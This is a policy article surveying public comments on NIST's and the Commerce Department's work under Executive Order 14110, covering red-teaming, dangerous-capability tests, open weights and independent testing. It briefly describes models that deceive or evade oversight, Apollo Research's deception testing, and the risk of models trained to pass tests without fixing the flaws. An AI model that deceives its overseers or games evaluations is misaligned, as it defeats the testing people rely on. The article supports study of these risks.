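# Public comments on how NIST and the Commerce Department carried out Executive Order 14110

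## The executive order and the comment dockets it opened

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. An executive order binds federal agencies, not companies, so Biden had to work through agencies to influence industry. Much of the work went to the Department of Commerce, and within it to two agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary technical guidance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls and surveys of defence-related industry, and it can compel companies to answer its questions.

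Between December 2023 and March 2025, NIST and the Commerce Department asked the public to comment on how they were carrying out Executive Order 14110. Each consultation had a docket, the public file where an agency collects comments on one proposal. Companies, trade associations, AI safety organisations, civil rights groups and many private individuals submitted comments.

### What Biden told Commerce to do

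The assignments that led to these dockets sit in sections 4.1, 4.2, 4.5 and 11 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023).

Section 4.1 contained most of NIST's assignments. Biden gave the institute 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write guidelines for developing and deploying AI safely. NIST already had an AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary manual for organisations that build or use AI, and now had to write a companion to it for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. It had to write a similar companion to its Secure Software Development Framework. It also had to start developing benchmarks for what AI systems can do, especially in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity where their abilities could cause harm. The section also called for guidelines on red-teaming (structured testing in which people try to make a system fail or cause harm) and on managing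 the safety of the most capable models, which the order calls "dual-use foundation models".

Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports, within 90 days, from every company that was developing such a model or showed an intent to do so. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies would report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), how they protected the training and the weights from theft or tampering, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters would report where the clusters were and how much computing power each had.

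Another part of section 4.2 concerned infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the business of renting out computing, storage or networking over the internet. Biden told Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Providers would also have to make sure their foreign resellers checked the identity of foreign customers.

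The order linked NIST's voluntary work to mandatory reporting at one point, by requiring the red-team results that companies reported to the government to follow NIST's red-teaming guidance. Until NIST had written that guidance, companies had to report any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself. The voluntary guidance could therefore affect what companies measured for their mandatory reports. BIS later loosened this link in its proposed reporting rule, which covers "relevant" red-team testing and omits the reference to NIST.

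Section 4.5 dealt with synthetic content, the order's term for images, video, audio or text that algorithms have generated or significantly altered. Commerce had 240 days to report on ways of tracing where content came from, labelling and detecting synthetic content, and preventing generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Guidance was to follow within another 180 days. Section 11 set a 270-day deadline for a plan to work with other countries on AI standards.

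Section 4.6 of the order assigned the question of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to Commerce's assistant secretary for communications and information, with a separate public consultation. Commenters still kept raising the subject in the NIST and BIS dockets because open-weight models fall under the same definition as closed ones.

### What counts as a dual-use foundation model

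That definition, in section 3(k), has five parts. A dual-use foundation model is an AI model that

- learned from broad data;
- generally uses self-supervision, meaning that it learns from patterns in the data itself and needs no labels from people;
- has parameters numbering in the tens of billions or more;
- suits many different kinds of use; and
- performs at a high level, or would do so after easy modification, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

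The order gives three examples for the last part of the definition. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically. Or it might evade human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". A model meets the definition even if its developer ships it with safeguards meant to block the dangerous uses.

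The first four parts are fairly easy to check. The fifth is not, because a developer learns what a model can do only by training and testing it, and the reports under section 4.2 were to cover training that was still being planned. Biden therefore set interim thresholds that a company could calculate in advance. Companies would have to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full capacity, would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. The order left Commerce to replace these figures with better ones and keep them up to date.

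### What an agency owes the people who comment

An agency that publishes a request for information (RFI) has not drafted anything yet and has few obligations to respondents. When NIST announced its RFI, it committed to posting the responses and using them to draft guidance, which it would then release for comment. Draft guidance gives commenters a specific text to respond to, but the final version is not binding, and no general law requires the agency to answer objections. A proposed rule, by contrast, has the force of law once it is final. To issue a final rule, the agency must generally consider the comments, explain its choices and respond to the significant points, and a court can set the rule aside if the agency has not done so. The law firm Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* notes that the cloud proposal places no new obligations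 on industry until a rule is final. If the agency never issues a final rule, it does not have to publish responses to the comments.

### The dockets

| Document | Published | Docket or document number | Comments due | Legal form | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on NIST's tasks under sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11 | 21 December 2023 | NIST-2023-0009 | 2 February 2024 | Request for information | Fed into three of the April 2024 drafts |
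| Cloud providers' checks on foreign customers | 29 January 2024 | DOC-2021-0007 | 29 April 2024 | Proposed rule | No final rule by March 2025 |
| Generative AI profile (NIST AI 600-1) | April 2024 | NIST-2024-0001 | 2 June 2024 | Draft voluntary guidance | Final version, July 2024 |
| Secure development practices (NIST SP 800-218A) | April 2024 | NIST-2024-0001 | 2 June 2024 | Draft voluntary guidance | Final version, July 2024 |
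| Plan for global engagement on standards (NIST AI 100-5) | April 2024 | NIST-2024-0001 | 2 June 2024 | Draft plan | Final version, July 2024 |
| Report on synthetic content (NIST AI 100-4) | April 2024 | NIST-2024-0001 | 2 June 2024 | Draft technical report | Final version, November 2024 |
| Managing misuse risk, first draft | July 2024 | NIST AI 800-1 | 9 September 2024 | Draft voluntary guidance | Gave way to a second draft |
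| Reports from AI developers and cluster owners | 11 September 2024 | BIS-2024-0047 | 11 October 2024 | Proposed rule | No final rule before the order's revocation |
| Managing misuse risk, second draft | January 2025 | NIST AI 800-1 | 15 March 2025 | Draft voluntary guidance | Still a draft in June 2025 |

In the notice that opened the RFI, NIST (2023) directed commenters to docket "NIST-2023-0309", but its *Reminder to Submit Comments by 2/2/2024* and later notices give the number as NIST-2023-0009. The four April drafts shared one docket and one deadline but had different origins. NIST (2024) said the RFI responses had informed three of them. It had relied on a virtual workshop, held on 17 January 2024, for the draft on secure software development.

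The cloud docket has a 2021 number because the project predates Biden's order. Trump signed Executive Order 13984, on foreign misuse of American cloud services, in January 2021, and Commerce asked for comments on it that September. The Department of Commerce (2024) then proposed a single rule to carry out both orders, and BIS stated that the proposal incorporated many of the 2021 comments.

BIS reported in the Federal Register (2024) that on 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The rule it proposed in September would have required companies to report regularly. Companies had therefore already submitted a first set of answers when commenters argued over whether such reports should continue, and in what form.

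AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, lists both proposed rules as unfinished. Its entry for the reporting rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), uses a copy from November 2024. Its entry for the other rule, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), uses a copy from March 2025.

The best public count of comments is for the RFI, for which NIST lists 242 entries. The number of respondents is slightly lower, since at least one company filed twice. They include the big developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), safety organisations such as Apollo Research and the Center for AI Safety, and rights groups such as Access Now and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Twenty states filed jointly. National Nurses United and Greenpeace USA each sent a comment,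 as did dozens of individuals, thirteen of them anonymous. NIST had warned that it might not consider late submissions, but it posted several that arrived after the deadline, including one dated 8 February.

The agencies also handled confidential comments differently. NIST refused any comment that came with a request for confidential treatment, so whatever a company told it in these dockets became public. BIS accepted confidential business information if the sender also supplied a public version. The public file on the reporting rule may therefore omit some of what companies told BIS.

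### What NIST asked in December 2023

The RFI ran to more than fifty topics, and NIST invited people to answer as many or as few as they liked in at most 25 pages. It wanted "specific and actionable" information. Grouped by subject, the questions were these:

- On generative AI, NIST asked about risks and harms, among them repression, interference with democratic processes, gender-based violence and human rights abuses. It asked where existing standards fell short, what skills and governance changes organisations needed, and how developers, deployers and end users should divide the work of managing risk. It also asked which kinds of documentation helped, how to define an error or incident, how to trace and disclose one, whether combined data needed tighter controls, and what checks might come before an application reached the public.
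- On evaluation, it asked how to design test environments and which metrics and benchmarks existed or were missing. The harms to measure included help with weapons of mass destruction, help for hackers, bias, effects on equity, and risks that arise when one developer refines another's model. NIST also wanted to know whether test methods held good over time and across sectors, and how to compare an AI system with existing practice.
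- On red-teaming, it asked where the method was most useful, what it could and could not find, and how far the answer depended on the testers' access to the system. Other questions covered the order of steps, the make-up of the team, the cost for small organisations, and ways to share information with outside testers without exposing trade secrets or private data. One asked whether the thing under test should be the model, the whole system or a particular deployment.
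- On synthetic content, it asked about tracing, labelling and detection, and about how well labels survive editing or deliberate attack. It asked how to stop models from producing child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, what changes when a model's weights are widely available, and what all this would cost firms of different sizes.
- On international standards, it asked about terminology, data practices, model training, ways to verify that a system is trustworthy, and standards for particular uses such as facial recognition. It also asked how to bring more kinds of people into standards bodies, how to get standards adopted, what they might do to competition and trade, and how to tell whether any of this diplomacy was working.

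In one question about designing red-team exercises, NIST listed chemical and biological weapons alongside discriminatory output and "hallucinations", false statements that language models present as fact. It did not rank the harms, so respondents were free to argue for their own order of priority.

### The request for more time

Industry objected early to the comment period, which covered Christmas and the New Year. Axios' *Industry pushes for AI executive order comment delay* (2024) reported on 8 January that industry wanted more time, and warned that any delay to the order's timetable could set back American action on AI. The industry letter, published the next day as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Multi Trade NIST Extension Request* (2024), was signed by twelve associations, including the Chamber, the Information Technology Industry Council, Business Roundtable and TechNet.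 They asked NIST for at least 60 more days, arguing that the subject was too complex for the time allowed and that a request for comment issued over the holidays would draw less informed answers.

In *240202 Comments RFI Artificial Intelligence NIST* (2024), filed on the original deadline, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said that NIST had refused to extend the comment period. It complained that businesses could therefore give only "limited feedback" and that haste might produce "potentially inferior rules".

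The complaint has some merit, since 43 days is not long for more than fifty technical topics. But the order's timetable left NIST little time for an extension. Sixty more days would have moved the deadline to 2 April 2024, less than four months before the guidance was due, and NIST still had to write drafts, take comments on them and revise. Despite the refusal, eight of the twelve signatories appear in NIST's list with their own comments, all dated 1 or 2 February. The associations could also comment later on the drafts, since the RFI came before any of them. Some later comment periods were even shorter, at 26 days from the formal notice of the April drafts and 30 days for the BIS reporting rule. Others were longer, at three months for the cloud proposal and about two months for the second misuse-risk draft.

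### Revocation and renaming

Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day back in office through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. That ended the instructions to Commerce, so officials no longer had a presidential order to finish the misuse-risk guidance or the reporting rule.

Much survived the revocation of Order 14110. The guidance NIST had already finished, which was never binding, stayed in print. NIST had cited its founding statute alongside the order in its notices, so its general power to write such documents did not depend on Biden's order. The Defense Production Act and the older delegation through which BIS uses it also remained in force. The cloud proposal lost one of its two legal bases but kept the other, Trump's own Executive Order 13984, which he left in force. In a further order in January 2025,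 the White House told senior officials to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110, which put earlier actions in doubt without cancelling them.

The AI Safety Institute (AISI), the body within NIST that wrote the misuse-risk drafts, also continued after the revocation. Biden's order does not mention the institute, which Commerce announced in November 2023 to help carry the order out. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), kept it within NIST, and gave it a new mandate that put more emphasis on standards, national security and work with industry. The renaming did not withdraw or finalize the second misuse-risk draft.

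The Congressional Research Service finds that some tasks in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, resemble those in Order 14110. The newer order provides for voluntary national security oversight of the most advanced models and does not require licences.

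## What companies and trade associations asked for

NIST's list of commenters on its December 2023 request for information includes the large AI developers, the chip makers Intel and Nvidia, security firms such as Palo Alto Networks, and associations for banks, credit unions, hospitals and telecoms companies. Many of these businesses mainly buy AI systems from others, so they had a direct interest in how responsibilities would be divided along the supply chain.

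Companies and trade associations largely agreed that NIST should extend its existing framework, fit duties to each company's role, and improve the science of testing before settling on particular tests. They agreed less about red-teaming and open-weight models.

### Building on the existing framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions. An organisation sets policies and assigns responsibility (Govern), works out what a system is for and what harm it might do (Map), tests for those harms (Measure), and acts on the results (Manage). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told NIST in *U.S. Chamber Comments on NIST's Assignments Under Sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11* that businesses saw the framework as "an essential step" towards responsible AI.

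The best argument for keeping the framework was that organisations can manage risk together more easily if they all follow the same approach, as BSA (2024), a trade association for business software companies, pointed out. For example, if a bank buys a tool from a software firm that built it on another company's model, the three businesses have to exchange information about risks and tests. A second, unrelated framework would make that harder.

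Microsoft (2024) sorted its own procedures under the framework's four functions to show how a large company might use it. Microsoft begins developing a generative AI system with an impact assessment, which belongs to Map. Under Measure, staff choose metrics for the harms they have identified and check whether safeguards reduce them. Under Manage, they run software that blocks problematic prompts and outputs. Microsoft wanted more guidance from NIST and made more than two dozen numbered recommendations.

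Business Roundtable (2024), an association of more than 200 chief executives, asked for broad guidelines that each company could tailor. It also asked NIST to explain how new guidance would overlap with existing work. The association was one of the twelve groups that had sought more time to comment.

NIST did write a companion to the framework, but Biden's order had already required it, so the companion is weak evidence that industry comments had any effect. Companies have kept making the same request. When NIST asked about the security of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, it received more than 80 substantive comments in March 2026. The first takeaway in the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) is that NIST should extend its existing regime rather than build a new one.

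Companies made a similar argument about international standards. BSA warned that country-specific standards could hinder global harmonisation, and urged NIST to work through the G7 and the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council. It also pointed to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, published in December 2023. Microsoft supported that standard because outside assessors can check a company's practices against it. Microsoft also asked NIST to help revise existing standards where possible, since new ones might contradict them, and warned against governments picking "winners and losers" among standards.

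### Dividing duties between developers and deployers

BSA defined a developer as a company that designs, codes or produces an AI system, and a deployer as a company that uses one. Developers know the kind of data a system was trained on, its known limits and its intended uses. Deployers know how they actually use the system and how that affects consumers. BSA therefore wanted both to carry out impact assessments of high-risk systems, each covering what it could see and change. The developer would give the deployer the information it reasonably needed for its assessment, and the deployer would monitor the system in use and report any problems to the developer. Companies that build someone else's model into their own products would have duties suited to that role.

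OpenAI tests its models at particular moments and under particular conditions. Its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) argued that businesses building on its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, should learn from those results and then run further tests for their own setting. Microsoft also thought the amount of extra testing should depend on the use. A company that puts a heavily tested model to a low-risk use might accept the remaining risk, while one with a high-risk use might run its own red-team exercises.

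Dividing the work this way makes sense when the harm depends on the setting, because a developer cannot foresee how every lender or hospital will use its model. It works less well for the dangers that Biden's order emphasised. BSA describes high-risk systems mainly in terms of consequential decisions about a person's access to things like housing, jobs, credit or healthcare. Helping someone make a biological weapon involves no such decision, and few deployers could test a chatbot for that danger anyway. Microsoft itself said that testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may require expertise that most organisations do not have.

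BSA argued that a company's duties should depend on what it knows, which would place most of the responsibility for these risks on the developer. OpenAI had accepted some of that responsibility in its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on catastrophic risks that tracked cybersecurity, weapons threats, persuasion and the ability of models to act autonomously.

### The state of the science

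Much of Microsoft's filing dealt with the weakness of existing tests. It argued that the field had no widely recognised scientific method for showing that a test measures what it is supposed to. A benchmark, or standard set of test questions, can mislead if its data are biased or the answers have leaked into a model's training data. Microsoft also said that researchers had concentrated on models, whereas people use systems that combine a model with other software, data and safeguards.

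Microsoft said one set of tests would not suit every system, and compared a product that summarises emails with one that summarises tables of sales data. An attacker might hide malicious instructions in the input to either product, but no single test input would work for both. The sales product would mostly return error messages if a tester ran the email tests on it.

The standard for a good result also varies by use. A system should stick to its sources when it answers factual questions, but not necessarily when it helps write fiction. Microsoft noted that people might want perfect accuracy from medical transcription but still consider a system successful if it made fewer errors than the average human.

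Microsoft concluded that people should rely on test results only as far as the evidence for the tests allows, and that NIST's guidance on testing "should not be overly prescriptive". But it still wanted NIST to define the main terms, set criteria for a good test, and advise on developing and maintaining tests. It also proposed a catalogue listing the capabilities and risks that federal agencies most wanted to measure and the tests that met NIST's criteria.

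OpenAI described an experiment to test whether GPT-4, then its leading model, made it easier to get information about creating biological threats. The company recruited biology experts and students and randomly assigned half of them to a control group, which could use the internet and other sources without AI. The rest had the same sources plus GPT-4. OpenAI found "at most a mild uplift" from the model, too small to be conclusive.

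OpenAI concluded from this work that testers should measure how much a model adds to existing risk, often called its marginal risk. It also conceded that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would significantly increase the danger of a biological attack, so the experiment could estimate an effect without showing how large an effect would be unacceptable. Such studies are also expensive, and OpenAI asked NIST to consider the cost when designing standards.

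Some critics of the industry shared this low opinion of existing tests. *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024), from the research institute Data & Society, agreed with a congressional committee that AI safety methods lacked scientific validity. It asked NIST to build consensus on sound methods that would also protect people's rights.

Weak tests are a good reason not to write one benchmark into a standard, but not a good reason to trust companies more, since such tests cannot reliably show whether a system is dangerous or safe. Microsoft said it often preferred metrics it had developed for its own products to public ones. Those metrics may well give the company better information, but they make it harder for outsiders to compare companies.

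### Red-teaming

Microsoft and OpenAI both took their definition of red-teaming from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Both said that red-teaming finds problems but does not show how common they are. OpenAI added that red-teaming alone cannot measure how severe a harm is. OpenAI uses the problems that testers find as "seeds" for a larger set of examples. Experts label these examples, and the company can then use them to test later models.

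The two companies and BSA gave different accounts of who should do the testing and what others should learn from it:

| Filer | When to red-team | Who does it | What others learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | When a system meets risk-based criteria that the organisation has set in advance | For high-risk systems, an internal team independent of the product's developers; specialist third parties for some harms | Customers receive "Transparency Notes"; security flaws go through existing disclosure channels |
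| OpenAI | Mostly before major launches, starting as early as is reasonable, with further rounds after adding safeguards | Outside experts working with OpenAI; businesses building on its models run additional tests | OpenAI publishes key findings in "System Cards" |
| BSA | When a system poses significant risks, and more than once where appropriate | The company's own staff may do it | No proposal on publishing results |

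Microsoft wrote that red-teaming should not be "a universal requirement", mainly because it takes scarce experts and a lot of time. It put the price of a typical exercise led by outside experts at $25,000 to $75,000 in early 2024. That price could matter to a small company with a low-risk product, but it is trivial next to the cost of developing a frontier model. Microsoft said its own red-teaming gave priority to frontier models and high-risk systems. Companies already sold red-teaming services, and HackerOne's *RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2024) describes the firm's business as continual adversarial testing.

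Microsoft based its requirement for independent testing on the way banks check their financial models. It usually makes a red team independent by having the team report to a different executive from the one in charge of the product. This protects testers from pressure by the product team, but they still work for a company that wants to sell the product.

BSA defended in-house testing by arguing that red-teaming can involve confidential information. This concern is real, but OpenAI's practice shows that companies can manage it. OpenAI had given outside experts access to models before launch, including versions at different stages of safety work. It argued that no organisation can easily hire leading experts in every relevant field, and that having outside experts grade a study helps show the evaluation is objective.

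The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* that outside testers have enough access, independence, expertise and resources to examine a model properly. OpenAI's arrangement only partly met that standard. The company looked for applicants without conflicts of interest, but it recruited the testers, gave them access and chose which "key findings" to publish.

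Months before Biden signed the order, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce agency, held a separate consultation on AI accountability. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), written for that consultation, had called for mandatory external red-teaming before developers release their models. BSA, by contrast, wanted policymakers to accept that companies could do this testing themselves.

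The Hacking Policy Council, a group of security industry experts, stressed the distinction between security testing and other kinds of AI testing, according to *Security group weighs in on testing, red-teaming aspects of NIST role* (Mitchell, 2024). Microsoft's comments show why this distinction matters for sharing results. Security researchers have established ways to report software flaws and list them in public databases, and Microsoft wanted to use these for AI security flaws after fixing some gaps. It said that no equally well-established system existed for reporting other harms, such as harmful content.

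Microsoft also said that companies had no clear legal basis for testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material, since a tester may have to generate some. It asked policymakers to consider a safe harbour, a limited legal protection for such tests. Where the law or a lack of expertise prevented a company from testing, Microsoft suggested leaving the work to specialist organisations already permitted to handle the material. For weapons risks, it wanted close cooperation with government so that a company would not have to approach each specialised agency separately.

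Companies' accounts of their own methods could carry particular weight because the companies had more experience testing these models than almost anyone else. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) later described NIST's red-teaming task as "informed in part by" the practices of labs like OpenAI. However, guidance based on companies' existing practices could also reproduce the gaps in those practices.

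### The split over open weights

OpenAI's response to NIST discusses open-weight models only indirectly. The company observed that bad actors can avoid watermarks, which are hidden signals that mark an image as AI-generated, by using models that do not add them. It also listed safeguards for a model, including prompt filters, monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies. A company that runs its model on its own servers can apply all of these to every customer, but someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without them.

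Companies argued about this directly in a separate docket, which NTIA opened in early 2024 to carry out section 4.6 of Biden's order. Meta (2024), which releases the weights of its Llama models, told NTIA that it also publishes safeguards, such as Llama Guard, that other companies can use with those models. Its commercial licence forbids a range of harmful uses. Meta also said it had sometimes withheld a tool because the risks seemed too high.

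Meta also argued that openness could make AI safer. According to Bastian's *Meta continues to advocate for open source AI*, the company said that closed models often only seem secure, because flaws in them can go unnoticed for a long time. If someone hacks a closed model, only its developer has the information needed to limit the damage. Hugging Face (2024), which runs a platform for sharing models and datasets, stressed the value of making AI broadly available to researchers.

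OpenAI (2024) wrote in its comment to NTIA that there are "many paths to safe and beneficial AI", and did not present closed models as the only responsible choice.

The companies' positions fit their business models. OpenAI charges for access to models it hosts, so a requirement to monitor users or cut off abusers would largely match what it already does. Meta cannot monitor or switch off a copy of Llama on someone else's computer, so the same requirement might stop it from releasing weights at all. Hugging Face needs other organisations to publish models it can host.

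More people can look for flaws in an open-weight model, as Meta argued, and they can study it without the developer's permission. But a developer that learns of a serious flaw cannot fix the copies that people have already downloaded, and a licence does little to stop someone who is willing to break the law. The benefits of openness may easily outweigh the risk when a model adds little to what people can already do, but the risk is more serious when a model gives substantial help with a weapon, because the developer cannot take that help back.

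The companies agreed more on evaluation. Meta told NTIA that it strongly supported NIST's work on benchmarks and on outside checks such as red-teaming, and asked the two agencies to standardise how threats are described. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, told NIST that open-source software and formal standards complement each other. BSA took no position on open weights in its filing.

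### Whether voluntary guidance is enough

The most serious objection to relying on NIST's documents is that careful companies may well follow good guidance, but a reckless one can ignore it and perhaps release its product sooner. The Center for American Progress (2024), a left-leaning think tank, agreed with BSA that developers and deployers need distinct responsibilities, but it saw an "urgent need" to define requirements for both. It also wanted NIST to include the principles of the AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding 2022 White House document, among its key measures for managing risk.

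Microsoft and BSA concentrated on what any requirement should look like, rather than on keeping everything voluntary. NIST could not make its guidance binding, so they had little reason to argue against binding rules in this docket. BSA wrote of assigning "obligations" to developers and deployers according to their roles. Microsoft worried about unreliable tests partly because, it said, policymakers around the world were looking to measurement for regulatory thresholds.

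Their proposals partly address the objection. Under BSA's approach, regulators could ask to see a company's impact assessments during an investigation. Outside assessment against ISO/IEC 42001, which Microsoft supports, would let customers tell which suppliers manage AI properly. Microsoft's proposed catalogue of tests might influence what federal agencies ask of the companies they buy from.

These pressures would work best on companies that sell to governments or large businesses. A developer with neither kind of customer could ignore them until an investigation began, perhaps after the harm had happened. A certificate for good management also does not show that a particular model is safe.

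Some frontier developers have since asked for more. Anthropic (2026) opened its June policy framework with proposed obligations for companies like itself. It described the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI as "young", much as Microsoft had in 2024, but still made concrete proposals.

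## What AI safety and security groups asked for

Groups focused on severe harm from the most capable AI models also replied to NIST's request for information. Broadly, they wanted NIST to explain how developers should test for dangerous abilities, who else should check the results, and which results should delay or stop a release.

Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, wrote *Response to the RFI related to NIST’s assignments* (2024) in their own names. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, submitted *FLI Response to NIST* (2024). Apollo Research, a start-up that tests whether AI models deceive people, also replied. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) concentrated on outside testing. Two replies came from biosecurity specialists. Esvelt, Gopal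 and Jeyapragasan wrote *Request for Information by NIST on its E.O. 14110 Responsibilities* (2024) for SecureBio, a research nonprofit, and Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments* (2024) for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests models for catastrophic risks, is not on NIST's list of respondents but later commented on the BIS reporting rule.

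### Tests for dangerous abilities

Esvelt and colleagues proposed three kinds of test for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Multiple-choice questions would measure the model's basic knowledge cheaply. Open-ended questions would be closer to how people use chatbots, and a second AI model could grade the answers. Practical tasks would show whether the model could help with laboratory work or only recite facts, although testers might need secure facilities or harmless substitutes for the dangerous experiments. They also wanted scores that rise gradually as models improve, because a new ability can seem to appear without warning on a pass-or-fail test.

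Pannu and colleagues wanted tests to measure whether an AI system gives people dangerous information or abilities beyond what public sources provide. OpenAI made the same comparison in its experiment with GPT-4. Pannu and colleagues thought NIST should start with pandemics because its time was limited and a virus that spreads easily between people could harm far more people than anthrax could. Their proposals covered both language models and biological design tools, which are specialised AI models that help scientists design things like proteins.

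For the most serious risks, IAPS recommended "adversary simulation", in which experts act out a realistic attack over weeks or months. It pointed to an exercise by the research organisation RAND, where 14 teams of three planned a biological attack. All the teams had the internet, and some also had a language model. Eight specialists in security and biology then judged the plans so that RAND could estimate what the models had added. People call this kind of exercise "red-teaming", but they also use the term for much lighter ones, such as an event at a 2023 hacking conference where about 2,200 people each had 50 minutes to make AI models misbehave. IAPS asked NIST to define each type, since a company could otherwise report either one as red-teaming.

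Apollo Research described how it builds a test. It first defines the behaviour it is looking for and how that behaviour could lead to harm, then designs varied scenarios that have only that behaviour in common. Next it changes details such as the wording of the prompts to see whether the result holds, looks for other explanations, and invites outside criticism. In one study of deception, it gave the model a scratchpad for writing out its reasoning. The researchers worried that the scratchpad might lead the model to play a deceptive character, so they ran another experiment to compare the model's behaviour with and without one.

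Apollo Research acknowledged that when one of these tests finds no dangerous ability, the model may lack the ability or the test may have missed it. Gruetzemacher (2024), in *NIST AI EO RFI Comments*, traced this style of testing to cybersecurity and distinguished it from work that aims to certify systems through precise measurement. These tests are better at finding danger than at showing that a model is safe, although NIST, as a measurement institute, might naturally want to certify models.

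### Independent testers and the access they need

According to IAPS, OpenAI had 50 outside experts test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each at about $100 an hour, which implies total pay of $50,000 to $200,000. Apollo Research might not count all of them as independent, since it wanted testers who don't work for the developer or otherwise depend on it.

Apollo Research gave two main reasons for this. First, a developer that knows how the testers work may, even unconsciously, train its model to pass their tests without fixing the underlying problem. Second, companies that check their own products can miss fatal flaws. As an example, it cited the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, after which investigators criticised how much of the safety assurance regulators had in effect left to Boeing.

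Independent testers also need to see enough of the model. Apollo Research explained what different kinds of access make possible:

| What the tester can do | What the tester can learn |
|---|---|
| Send prompts and read the answers | Enough for early exploration and some tests of behaviour |
| Train the model further | How close it is to having a dangerous ability, and how easily its safeguards come off |
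| Compare smaller and larger versions | How an ability grows with size, and what future models might do |
| Use a version without safeguards | Whether the model lacks an ability or its safeguards are hiding it |

The Future of Life Institute wanted testers to have the exact model a company planned to release, along with the results of the company's internal red-teaming. To protect trade secrets, testers could work at the company's premises and sign non-disclosure agreements. Apollo Research suggested a secure platform on which testers could not copy the model's weights and the developer could not see the tests.

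IAPS wanted testers to choose their own methods, and asked NIST to write standards on who selects and pays them and who decides what to publish. It said a separate board should ideally oversee the testers and hold them accountable. IAPS also wanted developers to give testers enough time, money and computing power, but admitted in a footnote that this support could undermine the testers' independence. It suggested that governments could fund some of the work or supply the computing power.

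The Future of Life Institute preferred that the government test AI models itself. Where that was not feasible, it wanted NIST to set criteria for approving outside testers, and developers whose models passed could display a certificate. Apollo Research also wanted testers to be accredited, much as the European Union checks the bodies that approve medical devices. It proposed that a government agency, perhaps NIST, collect reports of accidents and near misses to find out which tests had failed to predict them. Apollo Research would probably gain business from demand for independent testing, but accreditation and incident reports would also expose its own work to scrutiny.

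The groups wrote less about protecting model weights from theft. Schuett and colleagues included information security among the practices developers should have in place before making high-stakes decisions. They also wanted developers to estimate the chance that someone would steal or leak a model. A thief could remove a model's safeguards and ignore any limits on its release, so most of the groups' other proposals depend on good security.

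### Conditions tied to test results

Testing does little good if a developer can ignore the results. The Future of Life Institute saw this as a gap in NIST's existing framework, because a company could document a serious risk, decide the risk was acceptable to itself, and still comply.

Schuett and colleagues offered the most detailed way to close the gap. Their recommendations amount to the following process:

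1. The developer works out how its model could cause severe harm and who might be responsible, from a lone attacker to a state.
2. It decides in advance which test results would make the model too dangerous without further safeguards, and publishes its safety policy.
3. It tests the model at several points during development and again before release.
4. If the results cross the line, it adds the safeguards that its policy requires or does not proceed.
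5. For the biggest decisions, it also estimates the risk and compares it with a limit that it has set beforehand.
6. After release, it watches for misuse and unexpected abilities, and reports safety incidents to the authorities. In severe cases it may suspend the model or return to an earlier version.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already published policies that tied decisions to test results. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed the company to deploy a model only if it rated the model's risk "medium" or lower. Schuett and colleagues called these policies insufficient but a step in the right direction, and wanted every developer of a dual-use foundation model to have one.

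They added risk estimates because a developer can follow a rule about test results without knowing whether the rule keeps the danger acceptably low. They compared this with nuclear power, where operators follow many specific rules and must also keep the estimated risk of a radiation leak below 1 in 100,000 per year. As an example for AI, they suggested that a developer might release a model only if it raised the chance of a biological weapons attack in the United States by no more than 0.1%.

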